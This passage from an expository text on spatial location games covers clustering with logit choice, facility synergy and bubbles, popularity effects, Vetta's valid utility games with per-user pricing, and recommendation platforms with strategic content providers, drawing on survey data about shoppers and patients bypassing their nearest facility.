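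With three sellers and fixed prices, a seller who moves a distance $h$ towards a user raises the probability that he chooses her by $p(1-p)h/\mu$, where $p$ is the probability before the move. The effect is largest on users who are undecided about her and tiny on those who nearly always or nearly never choose her. In equilibrium, the total of $p(1-p)$ over the users on her left equals the total over those on her right. As $\mu$ approaches zero, only users near the borders between sellers remain undecided, and the condition becomes the comparison of user densities at the two ends of a seller's window.

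With $\mu = 0.2$ the three sellers are in equilibrium if they all stand in the middle, or if they stand at about 0.41, 0.50 and 0.59. With $\mu = 0.15$ standing together in the middle is no longer an equilibrium, but two sellers at 0.39 and one at 0.62 is. Each member of the pair gets 30.7 per cent of the users and the single seller gets 38.6 per cent. A member of the pair who moved to join the single seller would get about 30.4 per cent. This remains an equilibrium until $\mu$ falls to about 0.14, when a member of the pair would do better on the single seller's side.

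If $\mu$ is small enough, there is no equilibrium. A seller who locates just beside a rival then gets nearly all the users on its side of the rival, so sellers keep relocating, as in the classic street model.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for platforms that compete for users by choosing which models to offer. Suppose that when every user picks the best option, some platform can always gain at least a fixed amount $\Delta$ by switching models. Then there is also no pure equilibrium under the logit rule if the noise is small enough. So the exact tie-breaking in the nearest-facility rule is not always the reason an equilibrium is missing. For three sellers on the street, a pure equilibrium requires random variation in tastes equivalent to a substantial fraction of the street's length.

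### What clustering costs users

When all $n$ sellers cluster in the middle of the classic street, users walk a quarter of its length on average, however many sellers there are. In the planner's placement, which minimizes average distance, they walk $1/(4n)$ of its length, so clustering makes them walk $n$ times as far.

Users with varied tastes don't only want a short walk, though. If they choose by the logit rule, the average benefit of a placement to a user at $z$, net of walking, is

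$$\mu \ln \sum_j e^{-|z-x_j|/\mu}.$$

When $n$ shops stand at one spot, this equals $\mu \ln n$ minus the walking distance. The first term is the value of picking a favourite among $n$ shops instead of having only one. The comparison below of the two placements is for a one-kilometre street with three sellers and $\mu = 167$ metres, with all values in metres of walking per user.

| Placement | Average walk | Value of choice | Net cost |
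|---|---|---|---|
| All three at 500 | 250.0 | 183.1 | 66.9 |
| At 200, 500 and 800 | 142.3 | 113.8 | 28.5 |

The second row shows roughly the best symmetric placement a planner can choose. Users walk much farther with this placement than the 83 metres they walk with the best placement on the classic street. The cluster is still worse for them, but by 38 metres per person, compared with 167 on the classic street.

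Spreading the sellers out stops helping once tastes vary enough. Suppose an even number of sellers are in the middle, and a planner moves half of them a small distance $h$ to the left and half the same distance to the right. Each user farther out gains about $h^2/(2\mu)$, because they can choose the closer group more often. The users in the middle lose $h^2$ in total. The planner gains only if $\mu$ is below 1/2, and the same limit holds for small spreads of an odd number of sellers.

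Two sellers cluster for every $\mu$, which puts them too close together for their users when $\mu$ is below 1/2. Ten sellers cluster when $\mu$ is at least 0.4, and are too close together only when it is between 0.4 and 0.5. This happens because a planner would put each seller at the median of her own users, while the seller chooses her location based on the users who are undecided about her.

Whether the cluster is inefficient therefore depends on how social cost is measured. An urban planner worried about traffic would use distance, and by that measure the cluster is very inefficient. An economist who takes people's preferences at face value would use net benefit and, when $\mu \ge 1/2$, would find that no small change improves on the cluster.

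### Efficiency without an equilibrium

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, study creators who choose what kind of content to make. A platform shows each user the $K$ most relevant items, and the user picks one by the logit rule. They use the second measure of welfare, which is the users' total satisfaction, including the gain from having a choice.

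They prove that the price of anarchy is at most $1 + O(1/\log K)$, so the loss from competition shrinks slowly towards zero as users see more items. They also show that no better bound of this form is possible. The logarithm probably comes from the term $\mu \ln n$ above. Even if all creators crowd into one topic, each user still benefits from choosing among $K$ items, and that benefit grows with $\log K$.

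The bound covers any long run of play in which no creator would have done better by sticking to a single choice throughout. It therefore applies even when the game has no pure equilibrium. The three-seller street shows how easily pure equilibria can fail to exist when $\mu$ is small.

The result depends on how creators earn their payoff. In the model of Yao and colleagues, each creator's payoff is proportional to how satisfied its users are, so the creators' payoffs add up to welfare. In a location game, a seller's payoff is its share of customers, which counts them equally however satisfied they are, so it does not reflect the value of variety.

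Making each seller tiny also restores the existence of an equilibrium. *Most likely retail agglomeration patterns* (2020) studies a city divided into zones, where shoppers spread their spending by a gravity rule close to logit and a continuum of retailers may enter any zone at a fixed cost. Maximising a potential function gives equilibria. In every equilibrium, total spending equals the fixed cost times the number of retailers, so the number of shops is always the same and only their locations differ. No retailer is large enough for its own move to change anybody's choices, so retailers don't keep relocating in response to one another, as three sellers do. For the same reason, the model poorly describes a town with three supermarkets. Its shoppers also prefer zones with many shops, which is a separate cause of clustering.

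### Do people use the nearest facility?

Two thirds of grocery shoppers in the United States pass a closer store on the way to their main one, and the average shopper visits 5.4 different chains or store brands a month. These figures are survey results from FMI, the food industry's trade association, reported by Griffin (2026) in *Every shopper has a grocery map. No two look alike*.

The best distance measurements are older and come from the government's FoodAPS survey of 4,826 households, which ran from April 2012 to January 2013. Ver Ploeg, Mancino and colleagues (2015) used it in *Where Do Americans Usually Shop for Food*. The figures below are straight-line distances in miles from the paper's 2016 revision.

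| Households | To the nearest supermarket or supercenter | To the usual store |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.19 | 3.80 |
| Driving their own car | 2.32 | 4.02 |
| Walking, cycling or using public transport | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Receiving food assistance (SNAP) | 1.88 | 3.26 |

Even people without a car go nearly twice as far as they need to. These distances are averages, so a few long trips may account for part of the gap. Distance still matters, because people who ignored it would often travel much farther from home than 3.8 miles.

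People in the Netherlands seem to use both near and far supermarkets. In *Who uses what food retailers?*, 85 per cent of participants used supermarkets within a ten-minute walk and 80 per cent used supermarkets farther away, so most must have used both. This fits a rule that splits each user's visits among facilities better than one that assigns each user to a single facility.

Hospital patients also travel past the nearest option. *Rural Hospital Bypass by Patients With Commercial Health Insurance* covers about 2.17 million hospital stays by rural Americans and finds that 66.6 per cent were not at the closest hospital, rising to 77.4 per cent for non-emergency admissions. Some of these patients probably had no real choice, because a small rural hospital may not offer the treatment they needed.

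*Association of Quality and Technology With Patient Mobility for Colorectal Cancer Surgery* avoids most of this problem by counting only English hospitals that perform bowel cancer surgery. It found that 27.4 per cent of colon cancer patients and 30.2 per cent of rectal cancer patients bypassed the nearest such hospital. *Factors associated with bypassing primary healthcare facilities for childbirth among women* reports that 58.9 per cent of women in a Nepali municipality gave birth at a larger hospital instead of the nearest primary facility, without any complication or referral.

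The nearest-facility rule does not describe the choices of a large minority of users in the English study, or of a majority in several others. This doesn't show that logit is right, because many of the bypassed facilities were worse or more expensive, and a user who travels farther for lower prices is responding to a visible difference. Huff's attractiveness term captures such differences, but a fixed-price game with identical sellers excludes them by assumption. The surveys compare facilities that differ, so they provide little evidence about how users choose between two identical newsstands.

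The nearest-facility rule is least reliable where an argument needs users to respond to tiny differences in distance, as when a seller moves just beside a rival and takes everyone on that side. A modest share of users bypassing their nearest shop may not change the outcome much. In the three-seller equilibrium with $\mu = 0.15$, about 23 per cent of users do so, and the sellers still spread out. When tastes vary more, the sellers gather in the middle.

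Bypass figures also make people seem less concerned about distance than they are, because surveys measure distance from home. Ver Ploeg and colleagues cite time-use data showing that only 64 per cent of grocery trips go straight from home to the store and back. The rest are combined with work or other errands. Someone who shops beside her office may pass several stores near her house and still choose the one that adds least to her journey.

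## Users who prefer places with many facilities

Some shoppers drive past the nearest store to reach a place with several. Anshelevich and colleagues build this preference into the attraction rule. A user's cost of going to a place is the distance divided by the number of facilities there, and each user goes where that cost is lowest. One shop 500 metres away is therefore as good as two shops together a kilometre away. They call the extra attraction of facilities located together "facility synergy". The rest of the model is the same as the classic street.

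### Everyone in the middle

Three players have no pure equilibrium on the classic street, but under this rule all three standing in the middle is an equilibrium. Suppose one of them moves to 1/4. A user at 1/3 is 1/12 away from her and 1/6 away from the other two, which counts as 1/12 because two facilities are there. A user at 0 is 1/4 away from her and 1/2 away from the others, which counts as 1/4. Both users are indifferent, and she attracts everyone between them. That is a third of the users, the same share she had in the middle, and no other location gives her more.

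| Where she moves | Her share with synergy | Her share on the classic street |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.013 | 0.495 |
| 0.40 | 0.133 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 0.10 | 0.233 | 0.300 |

The first row accounts for most of the difference. On the classic street, a facility that moves slightly to one side wins nearly all the users on that side, but here it wins almost none because users will walk another 0.01 to reach two facilities instead of one.

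The proof for any number $k \ge 3$ follows the same lines. Let a player move a distance $t$ from the middle, leaving $k-1$ facilities behind. A user on the inner side prefers her if he is less than $t/k$ away from her, and a user on the outer side if he is less than $t/(k-2)$ away. Both stretches grow with $t$, so she should keep moving out until the outer one reaches the end of the street. This happens at the point $1/(2(k-1))$, where $t = (k-2)/(2(k-1))$ and her share is

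$$\frac{t}{k} + \frac{t}{k-2} = \frac{t\,(2k-2)}{k(k-2)} = \frac1k .$$

If she moves any farther out, she loses more users behind her than she gains in front, so she can never get more than the $1/k$ she started with. The same calculation shows that the cluster cannot stand even slightly off-centre, although Anshelevich and colleagues remark that it could. If it stands at $c > 1/2$, a player who moves to $c/(k-1)$ gets $2c/k$, which is more than $1/k$.

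At the equilibrium with all $k$ players in the middle, a player's best move gives her exactly the share she already has, $1/k$. If users divide the distance by $n^p$ instead of $n$, the number of facilities, the best move gives her $1/((k-1)^p+1)$, which is at most $1/k$ only if $p$ is at least 1. With three players and $p = 1/2$, she can leave the middle and get 41 per cent of the users. Anshelevich and colleagues note that the game may have no equilibrium for $p$ below 1, as in the classic case, and always has one for $p$ above 1. An equilibrium is therefore guaranteed only if users will travel at least twice as far to a mall with twice as many shops. *Most likely retail agglomeration patterns* also uses such a power, but its shoppers split their spending among zones, so a small difference in attractiveness never moves a whole stretch of users at once.

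### The lowest possible cost

Social cost in this game is the total of the users' distances, each divided by the number of facilities at the user's chosen spot. Suppose a spot with $n$ facilities serves a fraction $u$ of the users. Their total cost is at least $u^2/(4n)$, with equality when they live in one stretch of length $u$ centred on the spot. Each facility's share of the users is $u/n$, so this minimum is $\frac14 (u/n)^2$ per facility. The $k$ facilities' shares sum to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least $1/k$, with equality when all the shares are equal. The social cost of any placement is therefore at least $1/(4k)$.

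When all $k$ facilities are in the middle, users walk 1/4 on average, and dividing by $k$ gives a cost of $1/(4k)$. This is the minimum social cost, so the price of stability is 1.

Many other placements also have the minimum cost. The only requirement is that each group of $n$ facilities stands in the middle of a stretch of length $n/k$. Most of these placements are equilibria, including all those in which no facility stands alone. Evenly spaced single facilities meet the requirement but are not in equilibrium, because the facilities at the ends gain by moving inward.

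### Bubbles

Suppose that three facilities stand in the middle of the street and a fourth stands alone at 1/3. A user at 0.1 is closer to the fourth, but her cost there is 0.233, compared with 0.133 in the middle. She therefore walks past the fourth facility to the middle, as does everyone else between 0 and 1/4. Anshelevich and colleagues use "bubble" to mean a group like this, whose members live next to one facility's users but go to a facility farther away.

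In the same placement, the single facility gets 1/8 of the users, but its share grows if a newcomer joins it. The pair draws everyone between 0 and 0.4, so each gets 1/5. On the classic street, a newcomer can only take users from the facilities already there.

This placement is not an equilibrium, but Anshelevich and colleagues describe one with a bubble. In a version with 100 shops, the street is 1,929 metres long, with 98 shops at 940 metres and two at 1,900 metres. A user at 1,920 metres has a cost of 10 at either location (20/2 or 980/98). Beyond that point, each extra metre adds 0.5 to the cost of using the pair but only about 0.01 to the cost of using the large cluster. The people on the last nine metres, who form the bubble, therefore walk past the pair and nearly a kilometre further to the large cluster. Each shop in the pair serves 19.6 metres of the street. If either moved towards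 the end to attract the bubble, it would serve at most 19.5 metres, so both stay. The construction needs many shops, because with only ten, a shop in the large cluster would gain by joining the pair.

The usual proofs fail with bubbles because they assume that each seller's users form a single stretch around her. Under that assumption, the length of the stretch limits how far any user in it walks, and a move affects only the sellers next to the gaps it changes. With bubbles, a cluster with few users can still attract some from the other end of the street, and sellers who are not neighbours can compete for the same users.

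### How costly an equilibrium can be

Anshelevich and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 225/64, or about 3.52. Their proof compares the social cost of an equilibrium with the minimum social cost in four steps.

1. As in the Voronoi game on graphs, no facility has more than twice the share of another, because the owner of the worse-off one could join the other at its spot.
2. A bubble holds at most a quarter as many users as the cluster beside it. A member of that cluster could move to the near edge of the bubble. She would win all of it, and between her new spot and her old one she would draw about as many users as she used to draw from that side. She would give up only her part of the users on the cluster's other side, which is at most half of her share. The bubble can't be larger than that, or she would move. The cluster has at least two members, because a facility alone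 beside a bubble would gain by stepping towards it.
3. Now count the users in each bubble as if they went to the cluster that they walk past. This overstates their cost, since they chose something cheaper. A cluster of $n$ facilities with $u$ users then has at most $\frac54 u$ people to serve. In the worst case all of them are on one side of it, at a cost of $(\frac54 u)^2/(2n)$. This is $\frac{25}{16} \cdot 2$ times the minimum $u^2/(4n)$.
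4. By the first step, shares differ by at most a factor of two. The sum of their squares is then at most 9/8 times what it would be with equal shares, and it reaches this when a third of the facilities have twice the share of the rest.

Multiplying the three factors gives $\frac{25}{16} \cdot 2 \cdot \frac98 = \frac{225}{64}$.

Nobody has found a matching lower bound. The worst equilibrium that Anshelevich and colleagues know of has two pairs of players, at 7/32 and 25/32, and its social cost is 65/64 of the minimum. If the pairs were any farther apart, one player could gain by moving between them. The price of anarchy is therefore between 1.016 and 3.52. It is probably well below 3.52, because the proof of that bound assumes that every cluster has a large bubble beside it and all its users on one side. In the equilibrium with clusters of 98 and two shops, the social cost is less than 0.1%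 above the minimum.

### Two ways to count the cost

The measure of cost changed along with the attraction rule, so comparing 3.52 with the classic price of anarchy of 2 doesn't show that a preference for malls makes competition worse for users. For the same reason, the price of stability doesn't show that it makes competition better. The table shows four placements of six facilities on a street one kilometre long.

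| Placement | Divided distance (metres) | Average walk (metres) | Equilibrium with synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six singles, evenly spaced | 42 | 42 | No |
| Three pairs | 42 | 83 | Yes |
| Two groups of three | 42 | 125 | Yes |
| All six in the middle | 42 | 250 | Yes |

All four are optimal by the first measure, but the last is six times as bad as the first by the second measure. In general, the single cluster makes users walk $k$ times as far as they need to, so the price of anarchy of the synergy game, measured in plain distance, is at least $k$ and grows without limit as players join.

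Three evenly spaced pairs are an equilibrium under both attraction rules. Users go to the same spots under either rule because, when the groups are equal in size, the nearest one also has the lowest divided distance. The cost is twice the minimum in the classic analysis and exactly the minimum in the new one, only because the two use different cost formulas.

Divided distance also treats the benefit of variety oddly. A person who lives at the same spot as a single shop has a cost of zero, so 99 more shops there would not benefit her. Under the logit rule, a wider choice in one place is worth the same to everyone, wherever they live.

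### Lower prices in a cluster

Users may also travel to a cluster because prices there are lower, which a game with fixed prices cannot model. *Competition by choice* (1988), a Federal Reserve working paper, argued that firms in a cluster attract customers by making prices easy to compare, but then compete harder. *When Do Co-Located Firms Selling Identical Products Thrive?* (Bernhardt, Constantinou and Shadmehr, 2022) begins with Walmart and Meijer, two big retailers that both do well across the street from each other outside Champaign, Illinois. A mall in the centre of neighbouring Urbana, with low rents and no competitors nearby, lost three department stores and two groceries.

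In one model, two stores stand at one end of a street and a third at the other. Customers see a price only when they enter a store, and only some of them have time to visit both stores in the pair. The isolated store charges the monopoly price. If nobody has time to compare, the paired stores do too, and each earns half of what the isolated store does. As more customers compare, the pair's prices fall, and people come from farther away. At first the extra customers more than make up for the lower prices, but if everyone compares, competition eliminates the pair's profits. The paired stores therefore earn the most when some customers, but not too many, compare prices.

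Bernhardt and colleagues also let the three stores choose their locations on a circular street. When travel costs and the number of comparison shoppers are both moderate, two stores cluster and the third locates directly opposite them. When travel costs are very low, all three cluster. The pull of a cluster thus comes from how its stores behave, and it can be strong with only two stores.

### Users who follow the crowd

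Fournier and Schröder (2024), in *Popularity in location games*, study users who like a facility because other users go there. Diners may take a full restaurant as a sign of quality, and some voters want to back the likely winner. With two players, a user at $v$ who goes to player $i$ gets

$$\theta + a\,s_i - |v - x_i| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the value of the good itself, $s_i$ is the player's share and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of popularity. This is Kohlberg's model of queues with the sign reversed. A queue evens out the shares, whereas popularity amplifies any difference between them.

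The players' locations alone determine where users go under synergy, but often not under popularity. If $a = 1/2$ and the players are at 1/3 and 2/3, the left player may get none, 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 or all of the users, and in each case no user wants to switch. For instance, if everyone is on the right, the user at 0 prefers to stay there, since going left would save him 1/3 in distance but lose him 1/2 in popularity. The outcomes with 1/6 and 5/6 are tipping points. If slightly more than 1/6 of users go left, others follow until each player has half, and if slightly fewer do, everyone ends up on the right. Whenever the players are at most $a$ apart, either one may get all the users.

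What a player gains by moving thus depends on which outcome she expects, and Fournier and Schröder consider three attitudes.

- An optimist expects the best outcome. There is no equilibrium between optimists, because each of them believes that she can win everyone by moving close to her rival.
- A neutral player gives all the possible outcomes equal odds. Two of them meet in the middle if $a$ is at most 1/2, and have no equilibrium otherwise.
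- A pessimist expects the worst. Two pessimists can remain up to $a$ apart, because coming any closer would put all their users at risk. With $a = 0.2$, they may stand at 0.4 and 0.6.

The result for neutral players depends heavily on treating the possible shares as equally likely. If $a = 3/4$ and one player moves from the middle to the end of the street, her possible shares are 0, 5/6 and 1, which average 0.61. But 5/6 is a tipping point, and without it the average is one half, so the move gains nothing. The even split between two players in the middle is also a tipping point, because they differ only in popularity and any lead would draw all the users.

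Fournier and Schröder measure welfare by the users' total benefit, including what they get from popularity. When $a$ is below 1/4, a planner would put the facilities at the quarter points, as on the classic street. When $a$ is above 1/4, she would send everyone to one facility in the middle, and the other's location would not matter. Pessimistic players can reach this outcome when $a$ is more than 1/2. The second player then has no users, and she stays where she is because she expects none anywhere else.

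The price of anarchy again depends heavily on the measure used. At $a = 0$ the game is the classic one in which two sellers meet in the middle, and users walk twice as far in total as necessary. If we measure total benefit instead, the price of anarchy for the same placement is 7/6 with $\theta = 1$. With $\theta = 10$ it is about 1.01, because the value of the good far outweighs the walking. For neutral players and $\theta = 1$, the ratio falls to 8/7 at $a = 1/4$ and then rises to 5/4 at $a = 1/2$, where a planner would gain most by bringing all users together.

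## Providers who quote each user a price

In most of the games so far, a player earns more by attracting more users, even if a rival would have served them almost as well. In 2002 Adrian Vetta introduced a game in which a player earns exactly what its presence adds to total welfare. The players are providers, such as plumbers or delivery firms, who choose sites and then quote each user a separate price. In Hotelling's game, each seller charges all buyers the same price. The textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2007) presents Vetta's game in its chapter on network formation.

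### The runner-up sets the price

Each provider opens at one site from its own list. A provider pays a cost to serve a user from its site, and each user has a value, the most she would pay for the service. Once the sites are open, every provider quotes every user a price, and each user takes the lowest quote unless it is above her value.

The provider with the lowest cost of serving a user wins that user and charges the second-lowest cost or the most the user would pay, whichever is lower. Suppose it costs one plumber €20 to serve a household and the next cheapest plumber €50. The rival will not go below €50, so the first plumber can win the job at €50, or at a cent less if the household needs a reason to prefer her. If the household would pay only €40, she charges €40. Roughgarden (2013) adds, in lecture notes on the game, that these prices also follow from a subgame-perfect equilibrium.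 In his version, a site may be a place for a Web cache in a network, and the cost may measure how badly two technologies fit together.

In the following example, providers P and Q have each opened a site, and each of three users would pay up to €10.

| User | Cost from P's site | Cost from Q's site | Winner | Price | Winner's profit | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | P | 7 | 5 | 3 |
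| 2 | 4 | 5 | P | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | Q | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Welfare is the sum of the users' values minus the cost of serving them, here 8 + 6 + 4 = 18. Prices don't affect it, because providers receive whatever users pay. P earns 6, Q earns 4 and the users keep 8.

If P closed, Q would serve all three users and welfare would be 3 + 5 + 4 = 12, so P adds 6, which is its profit. If Q closed, P would serve the first two users and welfare would be 14, so Q adds 4, which is also its profit. A provider's profit equals the welfare it adds for every cost table. The winner's profit from a user is the difference between its own cost and the user's next best option, which is either the runner-up or going without. If the winner closed, the user would take that option, and welfare would drop by the same difference.

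### Welfare as a potential function

Let $V(s)$ be the welfare of a placement $s$, and let $s_{-i}$ be the same placement without provider $i$. The provider's profit is then

$$\pi_i(s) = V(s) - V(s_{-i}).$$

The last term depends only on the other providers' sites, so it stays the same when provider $i$ moves. The provider's profit therefore changes by exactly as much as welfare does, which makes welfare a potential function. With a finite number of sites, a placement with the highest welfare always exists and is a pure equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

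Suppose Q could move to a second site, where serving the three users would cost €3, €3 and €9. It would win users 2 and 3 instead of only user 3, but earn just €1 from each. Its profit would fall from €4 to €2, and welfare would fall from €18 to €16. P's profit would also fall, from €6 to €1, because user 1 could now get a quote of €3 from Q. Those €5 would go to the users as lower prices, so they would not change welfare. Q therefore stays where it is under Vetta's prices, whereas it would move if providers earned a fixed amount per user, because moving would double its share.

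The same difference gives the game for three players on the street a pure equilibrium, which it lacks when sellers compete for shares. If the cost of serving a user equals the distance, and every user values the service at more than the length of the street, the providers are in equilibrium at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, where a planner would put them. The left provider serves a third of the users and earns 1/12. If it moved right up to the middle provider, it would serve almost half of the users, but its profit would shrink to almost nothing, because the middle provider could serve all of those users at nearly the same cost.

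On this street, the planner's placement is the only equilibrium for any number of providers. Two providers at the same spot earn nothing, so either would move. A provider between two others adds most to welfare at the midpoint between them, and a provider at an end adds most when its neighbour is twice as far away as the end of the street. Only even spacing meets these conditions, so the price of anarchy here is 1, compared with up to 2 for sellers who compete for shares.

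Users still go to the facility that can serve them at the lowest cost, as under the nearest-facility rule. The equilibrium exists because a provider earns the saving it brings. That saving shrinks smoothly to zero as the provider approaches a rival, whereas a seller's market share jumps when it moves past one. The existence proof places no condition on the costs, so it also covers the nine-vertex graph and the three towns at the corners of a triangle, where two sellers competing for shares had no equilibrium.

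### Why no equilibrium loses more than half

There may be other equilibria besides the best placement. Vetta proved that their welfare is at least half of the maximum, using the fact that a new site adds less when more sites are already open. In the example, Q's site adds 12 if it is the only one and 4 if P's is open too. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If $S$ is a set of sites, $T$ is a larger set that contains $S$, and $x$ is a new site, then

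$$V(S \cup \{x\}) - V(S) \;\ge\; V(T \cup \{x\}) - V(T).$$

The game has this property because a new site benefits a user only by the amount it improves on her best existing option, and opening more sites never makes that option worse.

Let $s$ be any equilibrium, let $o$ be the best placement, and let $o_i$ be the site that provider $i$ has in it.

1. The providers' profits in $s$ add up to at most $V(s)$, because no user pays more than her value.
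2. Provider $i$ does not gain by moving to $o_i$. Its profit there would be what $o_i$ adds to the other providers' sites, so its present profit is at least that much.
3. Now keep all the sites in $s$ open and add $o_1$, $o_2$ and the rest one after another. More sites are open when $o_i$ arrives than in step 2, so it adds no more than it did there.
4. Together, the new sites raise welfare from $V(s)$ to at least $V(o)$, because extra sites never lower welfare. The profits in $s$ therefore add up to at least $V(o) - V(s)$.

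Steps 1 and 4 give $V(s) \ge V(o) - V(s)$, so the best placement has at most twice the welfare of any equilibrium. Roughgarden and many others instead divide the welfare of the worst equilibrium by that of the best placement, and call the price of anarchy 1/2.

An equilibrium can come close to this bound. Suppose P can open in East or West, and Q can open in East or in a remote village. One user lives in each place. The user in East would pay up to €101, the user in West up to €100 and the user in the village up to €1. Serving a user from a site in the same place costs nothing, and serving her from anywhere else costs more than she would pay.

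| P's site | Q's site | P's profit | Q's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | Village | 101 | 1 | 102 |
| East | East | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| West | Village | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| West | East | 100 | 101 | 201 |

Placing P in East and Q in the village is an equilibrium, because P would lose €1 by moving to West, and Q would lose its €1 by moving to East, where it would have to match P's price. The best placement has 1.97 times the welfare of this equilibrium, and the ratio approaches 2 as the €1 differences shrink. Q would pay P to move to West, but the game does not allow such payments.

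Here the two providers have different lists of sites. If all $k$ providers can open at any site, each must earn in equilibrium at least what any of the best sites would add to welfare, and the same reasoning lowers the bound to $2 - 1/k$. For two providers this is 1.5, and an example with six users who each pay €1 reaches it. One site serves users 1 and 2, another serves 3 and 4, a third serves 1, 3 and 5, and a fourth serves 2, 4 and 6, all at no cost. If the providers are at the first two sites, each earns €2. A provider who moved to the third or fourth site would reach three users but earn nothing from the one its rival could also serve, so it would still earn €2. Welfare is €4, but it would be €6 if the providers were at the third and fourth sites.

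The bound is useful even if providers never reach an equilibrium. If welfare is below half the maximum, steps 1, 3 and 4 show that the gains from moving to the best sites add up to at least $V(o) - 2V(s)$, so some provider can gain at least $1/k$ of that. If there are ten providers and the one with the most to gain always moves next, each move closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap between current welfare and half the maximum. No later move can undo this, because every profitable move raises welfare. Roughgarden gives a general version for other games with a potential function. He also shows that the bound of 2 holds for the average over any long run of play in which no provider would have done better by staying at one site throughout.

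### Valid utility games

Vetta proved the bound for a wider class of games, which he called valid utility games. A game is in this class if it has a welfare function for sets of choices that meets three conditions.

- A new choice adds less welfare when the players have already made more choices.
- The players' payoffs add up to no more than welfare.
- Each player's payoff is at least what the player adds to welfare.

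A utility game is basic if each player's payoff equals the welfare that player adds, as in the location game. The proof that the price of anarchy is at most 2 requires only that each payoff be at least this amount, so the bound holds for every valid utility game in which extra choices never lower welfare. The potential function requires equality, so a valid utility game that is not basic may have no pure equilibrium, and its price of stability may be above 1.

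Several games from earlier sections are valid utility games when we measure welfare by participation. Sellers with a limited reach serve at least the users whom nobody else can reach, and their shares add up to participation. The same is true of facilities whose users avoid queues, which explains why the bound of 2 recurred. The four towns where users minimise total waiting form a valid utility game without a pure equilibrium. So does the street with three sellers competing for shares, although the bound is trivial there because everyone is served wherever the sellers locate.

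Vetta also applied the idea to traffic routing and auctions. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) proves a price of anarchy of 2 for its game by checking the three conditions.

When opening a facility costs money, an extra site can lower welfare. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) therefore uses location games without fixed costs as its example of the simple case. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki explain in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) that Vetta's general guarantee includes an additional term that depends on the welfare function. The term comes from step 4, where opening the equilibrium sites in addition to the best ones may reduce welfare. The bound grows by the amount of that reduction.

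*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that the bound for valid utility games stays at 2 when players give some weight to total welfare. This altruism has no effect in the location game, because a move changes a provider's profit and total welfare by the same amount. In the example with East and West, even a provider who cared only about welfare would stay in the bad equilibrium, because welfare falls from 102 to 101 if either provider moves alone.

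### What the model needs

Providers must be able to charge each user a different price. If P had to charge all three users in the first example the same price, it could not charge user 1 €7 and user 2 €5. It would have to charge €5 to keep both, and its profit would fall from €6 to €4, so it would no longer earn everything it adds. Separate prices suit plumbers who quote for each job and firms that deliver. They suit shops much less, because all customers see the same price label, and a customer who gets a low price could carry the goods away and resell them to someone who would be charged more.

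Users can do badly even when welfare is high. In the best placement of the example with East and West, both users pay their full value and gain nothing. On the street with three providers, each user pays the distance to the second-nearest provider, which averages 0.306 when the providers are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If all three were in the middle, competition would push every price down to cost and the average price would be 0.25. Users would pay 18 per cent less, although serving them would cost three times as much. The providers would not stay there, because none would earn anything.

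A placement can also satisfy the bound on welfare and still waste a lot of travel. Suppose two users in different towns each value a service at €100, and serving a user costs €1 from the same town and €51 from the other. Welfare is €198 with one provider in each town and €148 with a single provider serving both. The first figure is only 1.34 times the second, but serving the users costs 26 times as much with the single provider.

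Providers must also know each user's value and their rivals' costs to quote the right prices, and where their rivals can open to choose a site. Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, studies basic and valid utility games in which each player has private information, such as which sites are available to it. If the players' information is independent, the price of anarchy stays at 2, but even the best equilibrium can be worse than the choice of a planner who knows everything by a factor of 1.58. If their information is correlated, both ratios can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of players.

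A mediator who already knows everyone's information and recommends a site to each player can bring the price of stability in basic utility games back to 1. The players follow the recommendations because none would gain by choosing another site. But such a mediator can also do harm. Fujii constructs a valid utility game with independent information in which the wrong recommendations lead to an outcome about 2.27 times worse than the best. Fujii leaves open whether this can happen in basic utility games such as Vetta's location game.

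## A platform that decides where users are sent

On a news app or a video site, a company chooses the attraction rule, because its software decides which item each user sees. Content providers are the players, and each picks what to publish as a seller picks a location. The company can therefore look for a rule that gives the providers a pure equilibrium and serves users well.

### Showing each user the closest item

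In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018), each user has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 for every item. Each provider chooses one item from its own list and earns one unit whenever the platform shows that item to a user. If the platform always shows each user the item that satisfies them most, it is applying the nearest-facility rule with satisfaction in place of closeness.

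In the following game, two providers each cover one of three topics.

| Topic | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

If one provider covers A and the other covers B, users 1 and 3 see B and user 2 sees A, so B beats A by two users to one. Similarly, C beats B and A beats C. Providers who cover the same topic get 1.5 users each. No pair of topics is a pure equilibrium, because at least one provider always has fewer than two users and can get two by switching to the topic that beats the other provider's.

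This cycle does not hurt the users, because after the first switch the providers always cover different topics, and any two topics give a total satisfaction of 2.0, the most that two items can give. It does burden the providers, who have to keep changing what they publish.

Other rules have the same problem. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz set four conditions for treating providers fairly:

- The platform never shows a user an item that gives him no satisfaction.
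- Items that satisfy a user equally have the same chance of reaching him.
- What one user sees does not depend on which other users there are.
- A user's favourite item has a better chance of reaching him than any other item.

Their stability condition requires a pure equilibrium to exist for any users and any lists of items. They prove that no rule that always shows something can meet all five conditions. In the game above, a provider with B against A always gets user 1 and never gets user 2. User 3 prefers B, so the fourth condition gives B a probability $p$ above one half of reaching user 3. B earns $1+p$, which is more than 1.5, and A earns less, so the cycle continues. Luce's rule gives $p = 2/3$ if satisfaction levels serve as weights. Only showing user 3 A or B with equal probability would end the cycle, but that would break the fourth condition.

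### The Shapley rule

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz solve this by letting the platform sometimes show nothing. For each user, their rule works as follows.

1. The platform draws a random number between 0 and 1.
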